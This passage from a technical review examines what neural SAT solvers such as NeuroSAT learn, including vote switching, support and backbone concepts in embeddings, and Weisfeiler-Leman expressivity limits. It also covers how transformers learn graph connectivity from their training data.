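Other collections of formulas are less carefully built. In *Transfer Learning from Foundational Optimization Embeddings to Unsupervised SAT Representations*, Pal and Kadıoğlu (2026) took 1,400 formulas from seven generators and grouped them by similarity, without using any labels. They measured purity, the share of formulas that belong to the most common category in their group, where a category is defined by both the generator and whether the formula is satisfiable. Groups that matched the generators perfectly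 but ignored satisfiability would score a little over 0.5. Groups based on embeddings from a network trained without labels scored 0.66, and groups based on simple averages, such as the number of negated literals per clause, scored 0.63. So in some of these families, even simple statistics carry some information about whether a formula is satisfiable.

### The switch to "sat"

On test formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT was right 85% of the time. It was right on 96% of unsatisfiable formulas but only 73% of satisfiable ones.

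Selsam and colleagues plotted the votes during a run on a satisfiable formula with 20 variables. For several iterations, almost every vote was slightly negative, meaning a weak "unsat". A few scattered votes then turned positive, too few to change the average much. Suddenly all the votes became strongly positive, and then they stopped changing. Selsam and colleagues saw much the same sequence on every satisfiable formula that the network classified correctly. When the network answered "unsat", the votes stayed weakly negative for as long as it ran.

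This pattern suggests that a high average vote means "a solution has been found" rather than "a solution exists". The two readings differ only on satisfiable formulas that the network hasn't solved yet. Running the network longer can change whether it has found a solution, but not whether one exists. NeuroSAT solved under 10% of satisfiable 200-variable formulas in the 26 iterations it used in training, and 25% when it ran four times as long.

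The weak "unsat" votes also make sense on this reading. On 100 satisfiable and 100 unsatisfiable formulas with 40 variables, the accuracies above mean that NeuroSAT answers "sat" 73 + 4 = 77 times and "unsat" 27 + 96 = 123 times. If its only evidence about those 123 formulas is that no solution has turned up, the loss is lowest when it gives each a 27/123 = 0.22 probability of being satisfiable, which is a logit of about −1.3. A more negative logit would add more loss on the 27 satisfiable formulas than it removed on the other 96. A network that only searches for solutions should therefore learn to give weak "unsat" votes and strong "sat" votes.

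A "sat" answer doesn't always mean that NeuroSAT has found a solution, since it also gave that answer for about 4% of unsatisfiable formulas. But when it answered "sat" on a satisfiable formula, a solution could usually be extracted from the network. The network classified 73% of satisfiable formulas correctly, and solutions could be extracted for 70% of all satisfiable formulas.

### Votes that match the solution by chance

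For most variables in the plotted run, one literal's final vote was clearly stronger than its negation's. The strong votes all had about the same value, and so did the weak ones, so the votes seemed to contain one bit per variable. Those bits formed a satisfying assignment.

Selsam and colleagues checked other runs and found that a literal's vote doesn't reliably encode whether the literal is true. The votes encode the assignment only when the function that computes them happens to preserve a difference between the embeddings.

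A simplified case shows why training leaves it to chance whether the votes reveal the assignment. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, and that after the switch every true literal has the embedding (10, 1) and every false one (10, −1). If the vote function returns the first number, every vote is 10 and the votes don't reveal the assignment. If it returns the first number plus half the second, true literals get 10.5 and false ones 9.5, so the votes match the assignment exactly. Each variable has one true literal and one false one, so the average vote is 10 in both cases. The logit and the loss are therefore the same too, and training doesn't favor either function.

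The literal embeddings are much more reliable than the votes. Selsam and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the embeddings into two groups with centres Δ₁ and Δ₂. For each variable x, they compared two pairings, x with Δ₁ and its negation with Δ₂, or the reverse, and kept the one with the smaller total squared distance. Clustering doesn't reveal which group is "true", so they checked both possibilities against the formula. This procedure found solutions for 70% of satisfiable formulas.

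The solutions must have come from the network. A trained probe could in principle learn to do some of the solving itself, but k-means receives neither the formula nor any labels. Guessing can't explain the result either, because forty variables have about a trillion possible assignments and few of them are solutions. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) counted a median of seven solutions for satisfiable formulas with 3 to 40 variables from the same generator.

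NeuroSAT also found solutions to problems unlike its training data. Selsam and colleagues translated graph problems, such as colouring a graph with a few colours, into 4,888 satisfiable formulas. These averaged over two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable formulas. After 512 iterations, clustering the embeddings produced a solution for 85% of the new formulas, so the embeddings still encoded assignments.

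Finding the assignment in the embeddings does not quite prove that the answer "sat" depends on it. An experimenter could test this by swapping the embeddings of a few variables with those of their negations after the switch, so that the encoded assignment violates some clauses, and then letting the network continue. If the average vote fell until the network repaired the assignment, that would be good evidence that the vote responds to a valid solution.

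### The same votes, trained to detect contradictions

Selsam and colleagues also trained the same architecture on formulas with a different kind of contradiction. They called the result NeuroUNSAT. Every unsatisfiable formula in its training data contained one of three small unsatisfiable sets of clauses, the smallest with three clauses and the largest with nine. One of them says that two pigeons must both be in a single hole that has room for only one:

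(A) and (B) and (not A or not B)

Each pair began with a copy of such a set in which one literal had been negated to make it satisfiable. Random clauses were added until the formula became unsatisfiable, and the last clause was then repaired as before to give the satisfiable formula. Restoring the original literal in the small set gave its unsatisfiable twin.

NeuroUNSAT was right on every test formula. Its votes became strongly negative when one of the three contradictions was present, so it could confidently predict "unsat", which NeuroSAT never did. Clustering again recovered more than the votes did, placing the literals involved in the contradiction in a separate cluster in 98% of cases.

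"Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision" reports no evidence that NeuroUNSAT had learned a general way to prove formulas unsatisfiable. The network appeared to have memorised a few patterns in the graph. A strongly negative average therefore means something like "one of the known contradictions is present". NeuroUNSAT has the same architecture, averaging and loss as NeuroSAT, so the different meaning comes from the training data.

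Both networks trained on minimal pairs, but this precaution did not rule out a shortcut. In the NeuroUNSAT pairs, the literal that mattered always belonged to one of three recognisable patterns, so the network could ignore the rest of the formula, however carefully it was balanced. Testing NeuroUNSAT on unsatisfiable formulas without any of the three patterns would show whether it can detect other causes of unsatisfiability.

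In a third experiment, the architecture was trained with a label for every literal, stating whether some satisfying assignment makes that literal true. The trained network predicted these labels accurately and gave reasonable answers after only a few iterations, with no sudden switch. It sometimes predicted that such an assignment existed when none did, and sometimes the reverse. The switch in NeuroSAT came with the single-bit label and training data in which finding a solution was the most useful thing the network could do. The third experiment shows that the switch is not a general feature of message passing on formulas.

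### Support, and what the embeddings encode

Clustering the embeddings shows which literals the network treats as true, but the embeddings contain more than one bit per variable. In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked in them for quantities that people use to design search methods for satisfiability. Their main candidate was support. A variable supports a clause if its literal is the only true one in that clause.

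In the earlier formula, suppose A and C are true and B is false. Only A is true in (A or B), so A supports that clause. Only C is true in (not A or C), so C supports that one. Both literals are true in (not B or C), so no variable supports it. A and C therefore each have a support of 1, and B has a support of 0. Support is useful to a search because it counts the clauses that would break if the variable changed value. The search can make B true without breaking any clause, but changing A or C would break one.

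Shoham and colleagues ran NeuroSAT for 500 iterations on formulas with three literals per clause and 500 to 2,000 variables, far more than the 40 used in training. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the embeddings vary most. The first component, PC1, accounted for about 90% of the variance and the second for about 8%.

The sign of PC1 gave the assignment. Near the density at which random formulas become unsatisfiable, only 3.2% of variables had the same sign for a literal and its negation. The magnitude of PC1 varied with support, as the figures below show for these dense formulas. Each percentage is the share of cases with a given support whose PC1 fell in the stated range.

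| Clauses supported | Size of PC1 | Solved runs | Failed runs, close to a solution | Failed runs, far from any solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.5 | 81% | 60% | 46% |
| 1 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 76% | 60% | 43% |
| 2 | 2.4 to 3.0 | 84% | 70% | 54% |
| 3 | 2.6 to 3.2 | 92% | 76% | 61% |

The paper's appendix swaps the 60% and 46% in the first row, but both are well below 81%. PC1 most clearly separates variables that support no clause from those that support at least one. The other ranges overlap so much that a PC1 of 2.7 fits a support of 1, 2 or 3. Shoham and colleagues also conclude that the network distinguishes low from high support rather than counting exactly.

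The decline seen in failed runs could be a result of failure, though they present it as a sign that the network needs the concept. In a failed run, some clauses remain violated and variables may still be changing value. If the embeddings lag a few iterations behind the assignment, they will match the current support less well, whether or not the network uses support to determine its next move.

A second problem is that support correlates with simpler quantities. In a random formula with three literals per clause, a variable that appears in 20 clauses supports 2.5 of them on average under a random assignment, while one that appears in 8 supports only 1. PC1 could partly reflect how often a variable appears, or the difference between its positive and negative counts. Comparing variables that have the same positive count and the same negative count would separate these explanations from support,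 as fixing the number of obstacles did for the grids.

The architecture alone can explain another of the paper's findings. After the first iteration, the assignment in PC1 exactly matches the majority vote, which sets each variable so that its more frequent literal is true. All literals start with the same embedding, and when every clause has three literals, all clauses get the same first update. A literal's new embedding can then depend only on how many clauses contain it. If PC1 rises steadily with that number, choosing the literal with the higher PC1 value gives the majority vote, regardless of what the network has learned about satisfiability.

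Shoham and colleagues also found that from iteration 30 onwards, fewer than two variables changed value per iteration on average, and that only embeddings with a PC1 between −2 and 2 changed. A number that moves in small steps must come near zero before it changes sign, so many search methods would produce a similar pattern. It is more informative that the variables near zero tend to have low support, because a good search can change those variables while breaking few clauses.

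To test whether support was useful outside the network, the researchers modified WalkSAT, a classical method that starts with an assignment and repeatedly flips a variable in a violated clause. Their version flips variables with a support of 0 two thirds of the time and variables with a support of 1 otherwise. It reached a solution about 1.5 times faster than WalkSAT. This is good evidence that support helps this kind of search, but it doesn't show whether NeuroSAT uses support in the same way.

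### One extra clause

The paper's most direct test changes the formula and observes the embeddings. It uses the backbone, the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. Shoham and colleagues generated formulas with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses around a chosen solution. They picked three backbone variables x, y and z, which we can assume are all true in that solution, and added the clause (not x or not y or not z), which makes the formula unsatisfiable. As a control, they added such a clause for three variables outside the backbone, and the formula remained satisfiable.

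In the control, the embeddings hardly changed. With the backbone variables, all three moved into the PC1 range that normally indicates zero support. This pattern was reportedly consistent across 100 such plots inspected by eye.

This test also closely resembles NeuroSAT's training. In each unsatisfiable training formula, every solution to the earlier clauses makes all the literals in the last clause false. The variables in that clause are therefore backbone variables of the rest of the formula, like x, y and z. The network was trained on millions of formulas in which one such clause decided the label, so it may have learned only that situation and not a general concept of backbones.

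The result also counts against reading PC1 simply as support. Each variable in these formulas appears in about 45 clauses. The generator excludes clauses that the chosen solution violates, which leaves seven equally likely patterns of true and false literals. In one of the seven, a given variable is the only one to satisfy its clause, so x supports 45/7, or about six, clauses on average. The extra clause doesn't change that number as long as x, y and z keep their values, yet PC1 falls into the range for zero support. Support could drop to zero for all three variables if the network flipped them, but that would violate about 19 other clauses. Printing the assignment and the actual support counts would show whether the network flipped the variables or PC1 fell without a matching drop in support.

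If the variables did keep their values, PC1 is better described as resistance to change. On ordinary formulas, resistance and support would be hard to tell apart, because flipping a variable that supports many clauses can leave many of them unsatisfied. The extra clause separates the two by creating strong pressure to flip variables with high support.

Shoham and colleagues ran a second backbone test on benchmark formulas with 100 variables, 30 to 90 of them in the backbone. No backbone variable had a PC1 between −2 and 2 when NeuroSAT solved a formula, but at least one did when it failed. The result for solved formulas follows from the link between PC1 and support, since a variable that supports no clause in a solution can be flipped to give another solution and so can't belong to the backbone. The criterion for failed formulas is weak, because a single variable out of as many as 90 is enough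 to meet it.

Apart from the extra clause, the study looked only at satisfiable formulas and mostly reports correlations. The researchers chose the concepts by hand from the literature on satisfiability, which makes it easier to miss an unnamed quantity that fits better. Setting PC1 directly would address some of these limitations. An experimenter could stop a run, change one variable's PC1 from 3 to 0.5 without changing the formula, and check whether the network then flips that variable more often than others with the same support.

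### A student trained on the embeddings

Shoham and colleagues define a concept as something that can be taught, and they tried to teach NeuroSAT's concepts to a simpler network with 91% fewer parameters. The simpler network couldn't learn from satisfiability labels, but it learned when they trained it to reproduce NeuroSAT's embeddings, which a linear layer had first compressed from 128 numbers to 64.

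The student was not given explicit labels for support or backbones. It had to match 64 numbers per node at each of 50 iterations, and these could include any information in NeuroSAT's embeddings. Its success shows that the embeddings are a much richer training signal than one bit per formula, but not that support and backbones were what the student needed to learn.

The appendix reports lower accuracy for the student than for NeuroSAT on random formulas, although the main text describes their accuracy as identical. At 4.0 clauses per variable, the student solved 45% and NeuroSAT 67%; at 4.1, 32% and 48%; at 4.2, 23% and 58%; and at 4.25, 16% and 43%. Both solved nearly all of the easier formulas built around a chosen solution.

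Another network, with a simpler update rule than NeuroSAT's, was trained on the original labels. Support again varied with the size of PC1, but on a different scale. In dense formulas, the range for zero support was 0 to 4.5 instead of 0 to 1.5. The same relation in two separately trained networks is reassuring, and the units differ as we would expect from the rescaling argument.

### A search that reduces violated clauses

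More broadly, we can describe such networks as solving MaxSAT, the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Unlike satisfiability, MaxSAT also has a meaningful answer for unsatisfiable formulas.

In *G4SATBench*, Li, Guo and Si (2023) trained NeuroSAT only on satisfiability labels and decoded an assignment from its embeddings at every iteration. In early iterations, many variables changed value and the number of violated clauses dropped sharply. Later, only a few variables changed, and the network often settled on one assignment. *G4SATBench* compares this with GSAT, a greedy method that flips one variable at a time to reduce violations. However, NeuroSAT changes many variables at once and can get stuck on an assignment that isn't a solution.

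Li and colleagues found no sign that the networks had learned the method behind most modern solvers, which backtracks after a contradiction and adds a clause ruling out the choices that led to it. When they added such learned clauses to formulas with 40 to 200 variables, a conventional solver could finish within a few steps. A NeuroSAT network trained on the original formulas classified only 85% of these easier formulas correctly, while one trained on formulas with the added clauses reached 100%.

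Mojžíšek and colleagues connect the greedy behaviour to a known mathematical technique that represents each variable as a unit vector in a high-dimensional space, with another vector standing for "true". An algorithm gradually moves the variables' vectors to increase a smooth measure of how many clauses they satisfy. At the end, each variable is set to true if its vector points broadly in the direction of the "true" vector, and to false otherwise. On this view, message passing moves the vectors, and clustering the embeddings rounds them to true or false.

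Their measurements include networks trained only on satisfiability labels. A random assignment to their 40-variable test formulas violates about 21 clauses. Clustering the embeddings of the network most like NeuroSAT gave assignments that violated an average of 1.3 clauses on satisfiable formulas and 2.6 on unsatisfiable ones. The minimum for the unsatisfiable formulas is 1, because each would be satisfiable without its last clause. The network therefore comes close to the best assignment even when there is no solution, which the MaxSAT reading predicts.

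A network trained only on the label bit solved 59.2% of satisfiable formulas, while one with the same architecture trained to output a given solution solved 56.8%. This may be because a formula can have several solutions, so training on just one can penalise a correct answer.

The MaxSAT interpretation applies to the embeddings rather than to the average vote. If the average vote measured how many clauses remain violated, it should rise steadily as the assignment improves. In the run that Selsam and colleagues plotted, the average stayed low and then jumped. A direct test would compare the average vote on unsatisfiable formulas whose best assignments violate 1, 5 and 20 clauses. The original training pairs don't allow this comparison, because the best assignment for each unsatisfiable formula in them violates exactly one clause.

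The MaxSAT reading also shows what support leaves out. Flipping a variable breaks the clauses it supports and repairs the violated clauses that contain it. The number of violated clauses therefore changes by

support − (number of violated clauses that contain the variable)

In the test with the extra clause, x supports about six clauses and appears in one violated clause, so flipping it would add about five violations, which is still far from zero. But some optimisation methods keep increasing a clause's weight while it remains violated, which would make the pressure on x, y and z grow until it offset their support. That could explain why their PC1 moved towards zero. Mojžíšek and colleagues suggest deriving NeuroSAT-like update rules from a method of this family but leave that to future work. Until someone does so, or shows that the updates follow the gradient of a specific function, "continuous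 MaxSAT optimiser" describes the networks' behaviour more than it explains their weights.

### Neural SAT solvers in 2026

Even in 2018, NeuroSAT could not compete with conventional solvers, as its developers acknowledged. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) compared it with classical search methods on random formulas with three or four literals per clause (3-SAT and 4-SAT). The comparison used a NeuroSAT network trained to satisfy clauses directly, since the supervised version did much worse. QuerySAT is a later neural solver. Focused Metropolis search is a classical method that picks a violated clause, proposes flipping one of its variables, and sometimes accepts the flip even if it leaves more clauses violated.

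| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | Highest density, 3-SAT | Highest density, 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 9.8 |

The percentages are for satisfiable formulas with up to 256 variables. The last two columns give the estimated maximum number of clauses per variable at which each method still works on very large formulas. Random formulas become unsatisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable for 3-SAT and 9.93 for 4-SAT. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, NeuroSAT took 14.6 seconds on average and focused Metropolis search took 1.8 seconds.

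NeuroSAT's density limit of 3.8 is surprisingly low, given that Shoham and colleagues' network solved 43% of formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables at a density of 4.25. The two groups used different training and formulas, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but running both networks on the same formulas would be worthwhile.

Conventional solvers in the main track of the 2026 SAT Competition must also prove their answers with certificates, for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, according to the competition's *Competition Tracks* page. NeuroSAT can provide a certificate of satisfiability when clustering succeeds, but it can't provide one of unsatisfiability. No standard message-passing network can distinguish certain satisfiable formulas from certain unsatisfiable ones, so even unlimited training couldn't make NeuroSAT's answers fully reliable. The winner of the main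 track solved 276 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026).

AI now contributes to this field mainly by improving conventional solvers. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes language-model agents that repeatedly rewrote the code of solvers from 2024, producing versions that outperformed the winners of the 2025 competition. The 2026 competition had separate categories for solvers that AI had written or tuned.

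Other researchers use a neural network to guide the search inside a conventional solver. This keeps the solver's guarantee of a correct answer, which neural solvers lack on their own (*GraphBench*, 2025). Because consulting a network throughout the search is slow on large formulas, *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* (2026) uses one only to choose the order in which the solver first tries variables.

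Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *SAT-ACT*, trained a network to score each possible next choice during the search. To get training data, they stopped a solver at many points, tried several choices from each, and recorded how much work each choice led to. The network learned to give the better choice in a pair the higher score. This reduced search on three families of formulas and improved running times on competition problems. Unlike NeuroSAT's votes, these scores are trained directly, on comparisons between two choices, so their order has a defined meaning. Their zero is still arbitrary, because the ranking loss depends only on differences between scores.

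## Limits on what a network's score can stand for: satisfiability and connectivity

A network's design can rule out an interpretation of its scores before training. DSP's four-step reach was one such limit. Two others concern satisfiability and connectivity (whether a path joins two nodes of a graph).

### Two formulas that look the same

Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, give a small example with two formulas. Both contain these four clauses:

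(A or not C) and (not A or C) and (A or B) and (not A or not B)

The first two clauses force A and C to be equal, and the other two force A and B to differ. The satisfiable formula adds (B or C) and (not B or not C), so B and C must differ. Setting A and C to true and B to false satisfies every clause. The unsatisfiable formula adds (B or not C) and (not B or C), so B must equal C and therefore A, but B must also differ from A.

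Colour refinement, also called the Weisfeiler-Leman test, is a procedure for telling graphs apart. On the kind of graph NeuroSAT uses, it starts by giving all literals one colour and all clauses another. Each round then recolours every node based on its old colour and its neighbours' colours, treating the link between a literal and its negation separately. The procedure stops when a round no longer splits any group of same-coloured nodes. If two graphs then have different numbers of nodes of some colour, the graphs are different.

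In both formulas, every clause contains two literals, and every literal appears in two clauses and has one negation. All six literals therefore still share a colour after the first round, as do all six clauses, so later rounds change nothing.

A message-passing network follows the same steps with lists of numbers instead of colours. If nodes of the same type start with the same state, nodes that share a colour have the same state after every layer. NeuroSAT would therefore give all twelve literals in the two formulas the same vote, and both formulas the same average. If both were in the training data, their gradients with respect to the logit, p − 1 and p, would cancel at p = 0.5. No such network can score every satisfiable formula higher than every unsatisfiable one.

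The literal embeddings do no better than the votes here. A and not A have the same embedding, so clustering can't recover a solution even from the satisfiable formula.

To see what the network is missing, we can link any two literals that must have the same truth value:

```
Satisfiable:     A -- C -- not B -- back to A
                 not A -- not C -- B -- back to not A

Unsatisfiable:   A -- C -- B -- not A -- not C -- not B -- back to A
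```

The satisfiable formula gives two separate rings of three literals, and a solution makes all the literals in one ring true and all those in the other false. The unsatisfiable formula gives a single ring of six literals that contains both A and not A. Every literal has two neighbours in both formulas. Three steps from A lead back to A in the first formula and to not A in the second, but the network cannot detect when a message has returned to A.

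*MILP-SAT-GNN* (Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia, 2025) uses another pair of formulas, in which the rings are easier to see. One formula puts six variables in a single ring, and the other puts them in two rings of three. In both, each variable must differ from its neighbours. Alternating true and false satisfies the ring of six, but no assignment satisfies a ring of three. Colour refinement can't separate these formulas either.

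### Colouring groups of nodes

A stronger version of the test gives a colour to every ordered group of k nodes instead of to each individual node. Larger values of k give more powerful tests, which together form the Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy. Researchers have built networks to match various levels of this hierarchy. Groups of three are enough to separate the two formulas with A, B and C.

Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that for every k there are a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula that the test with groups of k nodes can't tell apart. The clauses in these formulas have at most three literals, and the number of variables grows only in proportion to k.

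The proof adapts a construction that Cai, Fürer and Immerman published in 1992. The task is to give each edge a direction, in a connected graph where every node has an odd number of edges, so that an even number of edges leave each node. Each edge leaves exactly one node, so the numbers of departing edges add up to the total number of edges. A sum of even numbers is even, so the task is impossible if the total is odd. The task is possible whenever the total is even.

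Four nodes that are all linked to one another have six edges, which can be directed so that two leave each of three nodes and none leave the fourth. If one edge instead counts as leaving both of its ends or neither, the total becomes seven or five, and the task is impossible. Peltonen and Wattenhofer write both versions of the task as formulas. The changed edge has the same kind of surroundings as any other, and on suitable large graphs, groups of k nodes are too small to reveal it.

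Guessing the values of a few variables doesn't remove the problem. If the test with groups of k nodes can't separate two formulas, then any choice of values for up to about k/2 variables in one formula has a matching choice in the other, and ordinary colour refinement can't separate the resulting formulas. A network that sets variables one at a time can therefore reach the same state on a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one.

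Peltonen and Wattenhofer point out that this limit is unrelated to how hard satisfiability is to compute. Planar formulas, whose graphs can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, are as hard to solve in the worst case as formulas in general, yet groups of four nodes are enough to tell any two of them apart.

### How often the limit matters

A formula as regular as the three-variable examples rarely arises by chance. Peltonen and Wattenhofer measured how often regularity prevents a network from outputting a solution. They took satisfiable formulas, ran colour refinement, and added clauses that force literals of the same colour to have the same truth value. They then checked whether each formula still had a solution. If it didn't, no ordinary message-passing network could output a solution to the original, because such a network must treat those literals alike.

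| Satisfiable formulas | Number tested | Still had a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Random, three literals per clause | 2,149 | 100% |
| Finding cliques in random graphs | 2,100 | 98% |
| SAT Competition, all | 448 | 52% |
| SAT Competition, cryptography | 42 | 45% |
| SAT Competition, scheduling | 35 | 20% |
| SAT Competition, circuit multipliers | 11 | 0% |

Three rounds of refinement were nearly always enough for random formulas. Formulas from NeuroSAT's generator needed only two, and the network runs for 26 iterations, so the limit can't explain why NeuroSAT missed 27% of the satisfiable formulas in its 40-variable test. The limit could matter a great deal to someone applying the network to scheduling problems.

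Passing this check is necessary for a network to find a solution, but not sufficient. On many random formulas, colour refinement gives every literal its own colour, so the check is trivial to pass. The network still has to compute which literals should be true.

A network can get around this limit if every node starts with its own random number, because it can then identify A when a message returns to it. Cardillo and colleagues prove that for any finite set of formulas and any error rate above zero, some network with random node features misclassifies each formula with probability no higher than that rate. They also prove that random features aren't needed when colour refinement gives every variable and every clause in a formula its own colour.

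These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The set of formulas is also fixed in advance, so a network that had memorised all the answers would satisfy the theorem. Random features make a score harder to interpret, because the same formula can get a different value on each run. Anyone reporting such a score should average it over several runs and state how much it varies.

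### Two ways to judge connectivity

The transformers that Ye and colleagues trained to recognise connected nodes have a different limit, which depends on distance. The earlier limit doesn't apply because their input identifies every node. Ye and colleagues also analyse a simplified transformer, whose weights split into two parts that test for connectivity in different ways.

Let M be a matrix with a row and a column for every node. An entry is 1 if its two nodes are the same or joined by an edge, and 0 otherwise. The entry for nodes i and j in Mᵏ is the number of ways to get from i to j in k steps, where each step either follows an edge or stays in place. This number is positive exactly when the nodes are at most k edges apart.

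The first part of the weights, the algorithmic channel, computes these powers of M. The first layer compares the neighbour lists of each pair of nodes, which gives M², then uses the result to combine neighbour lists, which gives M³. The next layer does the same with M³ and reaches M⁹. Each layer triples the distance covered, so the limit for a network with L layers is 3ᴸ edges.

The second part, the heuristic channel, adds up each node's neighbour list, which leaves only the node's degree, then multiplies the degrees of the two nodes. Two nodes with many edges each get a high score whether or not a path joins them. The score is a reasonable guess at connectivity in a typical random graph, because most nodes with several edges belong to the same large component.

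Ye and colleagues prove that the weights must split in this way if they are nonnegative and every layer treats the nodes alike, regardless of numbering. They trained their networks without these restrictions, and the weights still came close to this form.

They also prove that the limit on distance is exact. Any L-layer network with nonnegative weights makes a mistake on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. If some layer gives a positive score to two nodes in separate components, the error carries through to the output. Otherwise, each layer can at most triple the distance that information about a node has spread, so the network misses a connected pair 3^L + 1 edges apart. The trained networks behaved as the proof predicts, even though their weights were not restricted to be nonnegative. Those with two layers were over 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and those with three layers on pairs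 up to 27 apart, but neither was reliable at greater distances.

The two channels disagree on this graph of seven nodes:

```
a -- b -- c -- d        e -- f
                         \  /
                          g
```

One layer is enough for the algorithmic channel, since no two connected nodes are more than three edges apart. The degrees below include each node's link to itself.

| Pair | Connected | Three-step routes | Product of degrees |
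|---|---|---|---|
| a and d | Yes | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| b and c | Yes | 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| b and e | No | 0 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

The number of routes is positive only for the connected pairs. The product of degrees is the same for b and c as for b and e, and it is lowest for a and d, which are connected.

A score that adds the number of routes to a weighted product of degrees can also fail to separate connected pairs from unconnected ones. With a weight of 0.2, a and d score 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the unconnected pair, b and e, scores 0 + 1.8 = 1.8. With any larger weight, b and e score higher than a and d.

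### How the training graphs decide

Each pair of nodes has a label in this task, but nothing in the labels says which channel should produce the answer. The gradient settles that. Let q be the network's probability that a pair is connected, and let D be the amount by which the pair's score rises when the heuristic channel gets a little stronger. Up to a constant factor, the loss then changes at this rate:

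(sum of D over unconnected pairs) − (sum of D × (1 − q)/q over connected pairs)

Training weakens the heuristic channel if the result is positive and strengthens it if the result is negative. A connected pair with q = 0.99 counts for 0.01 × D. One stuck at q = 0.1 counts for 9 × D, as much as nine unconnected pairs with the same D.

When two nodes are too far apart for the algorithmic channel, it adds nothing to their score, and training can reduce the loss on that pair only by strengthening the heuristic channel. Connected graphs that exceed this distance limit therefore favour the degree heuristic. In graphs within the limit, the algorithmic channel can handle the connected pairs, and the unconnected pairs push the heuristic channel towards zero.

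Both channels grow early in training because every connected pair still has a low q. In a one-layer network, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. The proof that the heuristic channel later disappears assumes that the unconnected pairs outweigh the connected ones in the formula above, and whether they do depends on the data.

Ye and colleagues trained the two-layer transformers mentioned earlier on random graphs with 20 nodes and an average of about 1.5 edges per node. The networks did well on random graphs but failed on two separate chains of ten nodes each, and on two separate cliques of the same size. A single error among the table's 400 entries counts as failure, so these results don't mean that the networks were wrong about most pairs.

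The chains were not too long for these networks, since the ends of a ten-node chain are nine edges apart, exactly the limit for two layers. When Ye and colleagues removed all graphs with a diameter above nine from the training data, the same kind of transformer succeeded on the chains and did better on the cliques. The two versions have the same design and task, but the scores of the one trained without this restriction depend much more on degrees.

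The training graphs shouldn't be too easy either. A one-layer network can handle paths of three edges, and it did best when trained on graphs with diameters up to three. With a maximum of two it failed on slightly longer chains, and with a maximum of four it struggled on short ones as well. A few graphs with diameters above three did no harm. The network still made perfect predictions on pairs of chains when the algorithmic channel accounted for more than about 90% of the weights' total squared size.

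*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found a similar contrast between kinds of graph. Transformers trained on grid graphs reached near-perfect accuracy on new examples, while those trained on separate chains failed to generalise. Because the second group had trained on chains, a mismatch between training and test graphs can't fully explain the failure. The paper suggests that a network can place the nodes of a grid in a low-dimensional space where their positions make connectivity easy to infer, and that separate chains have no such simple arrangement. If so, a network may give two grid nodes a high score based on their positions, without following any path between them.

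### Reachable sets that can be checked

A single number per pair can be interpreted in many ways. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more specific interpretation of the internal states of small transformers. These networks received a graph with one-way edges, a start and a goal, and had to name the next node on a path to the goal. Under this interpretation, the state of each node stores the set of nodes reachable from it within some number of steps, or in some cases the set of nodes that can reach it.

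Each layer enlarges these sets by merging them. In the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5, the first layer can give node 1 the set {1, 2} and node 3 the set {3, 4}. A second layer can extend them to {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}. Node 3 is now the farthest node in node 1's set, so a third layer can merge the two sets and give node 1 all five nodes. The distance covered can double with every layer.

This reading makes a prediction for every node at every layer, and an ordinary search program can compute what each set should contain. Saparov and colleagues tested it by working backwards from the output:

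1. They changed each attention weight, which controls how much information one position takes from another, and kept those that had a clear effect on the answer or on a later attention weight that mattered.
2. They replaced each node's name in the input with an unused one, and separately removed the information about each position, to find out what those attention weights depended on.
3. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried information about every node on the path to the final output.

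They applied this to 2,000 graphs, 100 for each distance the network had to search. The merging procedure explained almost all the examples in networks that had learned the task, but not in an untrained network with random weights.

The method discarded attention operations that didn't fit the proposal, so the networks may also have used shortcuts on some examples, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge. A more direct test would change one stored set. An experimenter could take node 3's state from a run in which the edge from 4 to 5 was missing, insert it into a run on the complete chain, and check whether node 5 is missing from node 1's set after the next merge.

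Accuracy alone would not have explained why a network trained on searches of up to 12 steps also managed 13 and 14 steps, but nothing longer. In their analysis, Saparov and colleagues found that many merges didn't use the largest sets available, so the distance covered grew by less than a factor of two per layer. The network had more layers than it needed, so training didn't reward larger merges.

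As in Ye and colleagues' experiments, the training data mattered. Simple random graphs rarely require a search of more than one or two steps, and a network trained on them did badly on longer searches. A network trained on graphs with an even mix of distances was nearly perfect on all test sets. But with eight layers and a fixed width, the chance that training succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. In tests on graphs of up to 31 nodes, making the network larger didn't reliably help.

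### Limits and ordinary test data

*The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* (2020) notes that the usual real-world benchmarks contain no graphs that colour refinement fails to tell apart, so they don't expose the limit on message passing. The paper therefore introduced EXP, a data set of formula pairs like the one with A, B and C. A standard message-passing network must give both formulas in a pair the same score, so its accuracy is exactly 50% and any score it gives to whole formulas has an AUC of 0.5.

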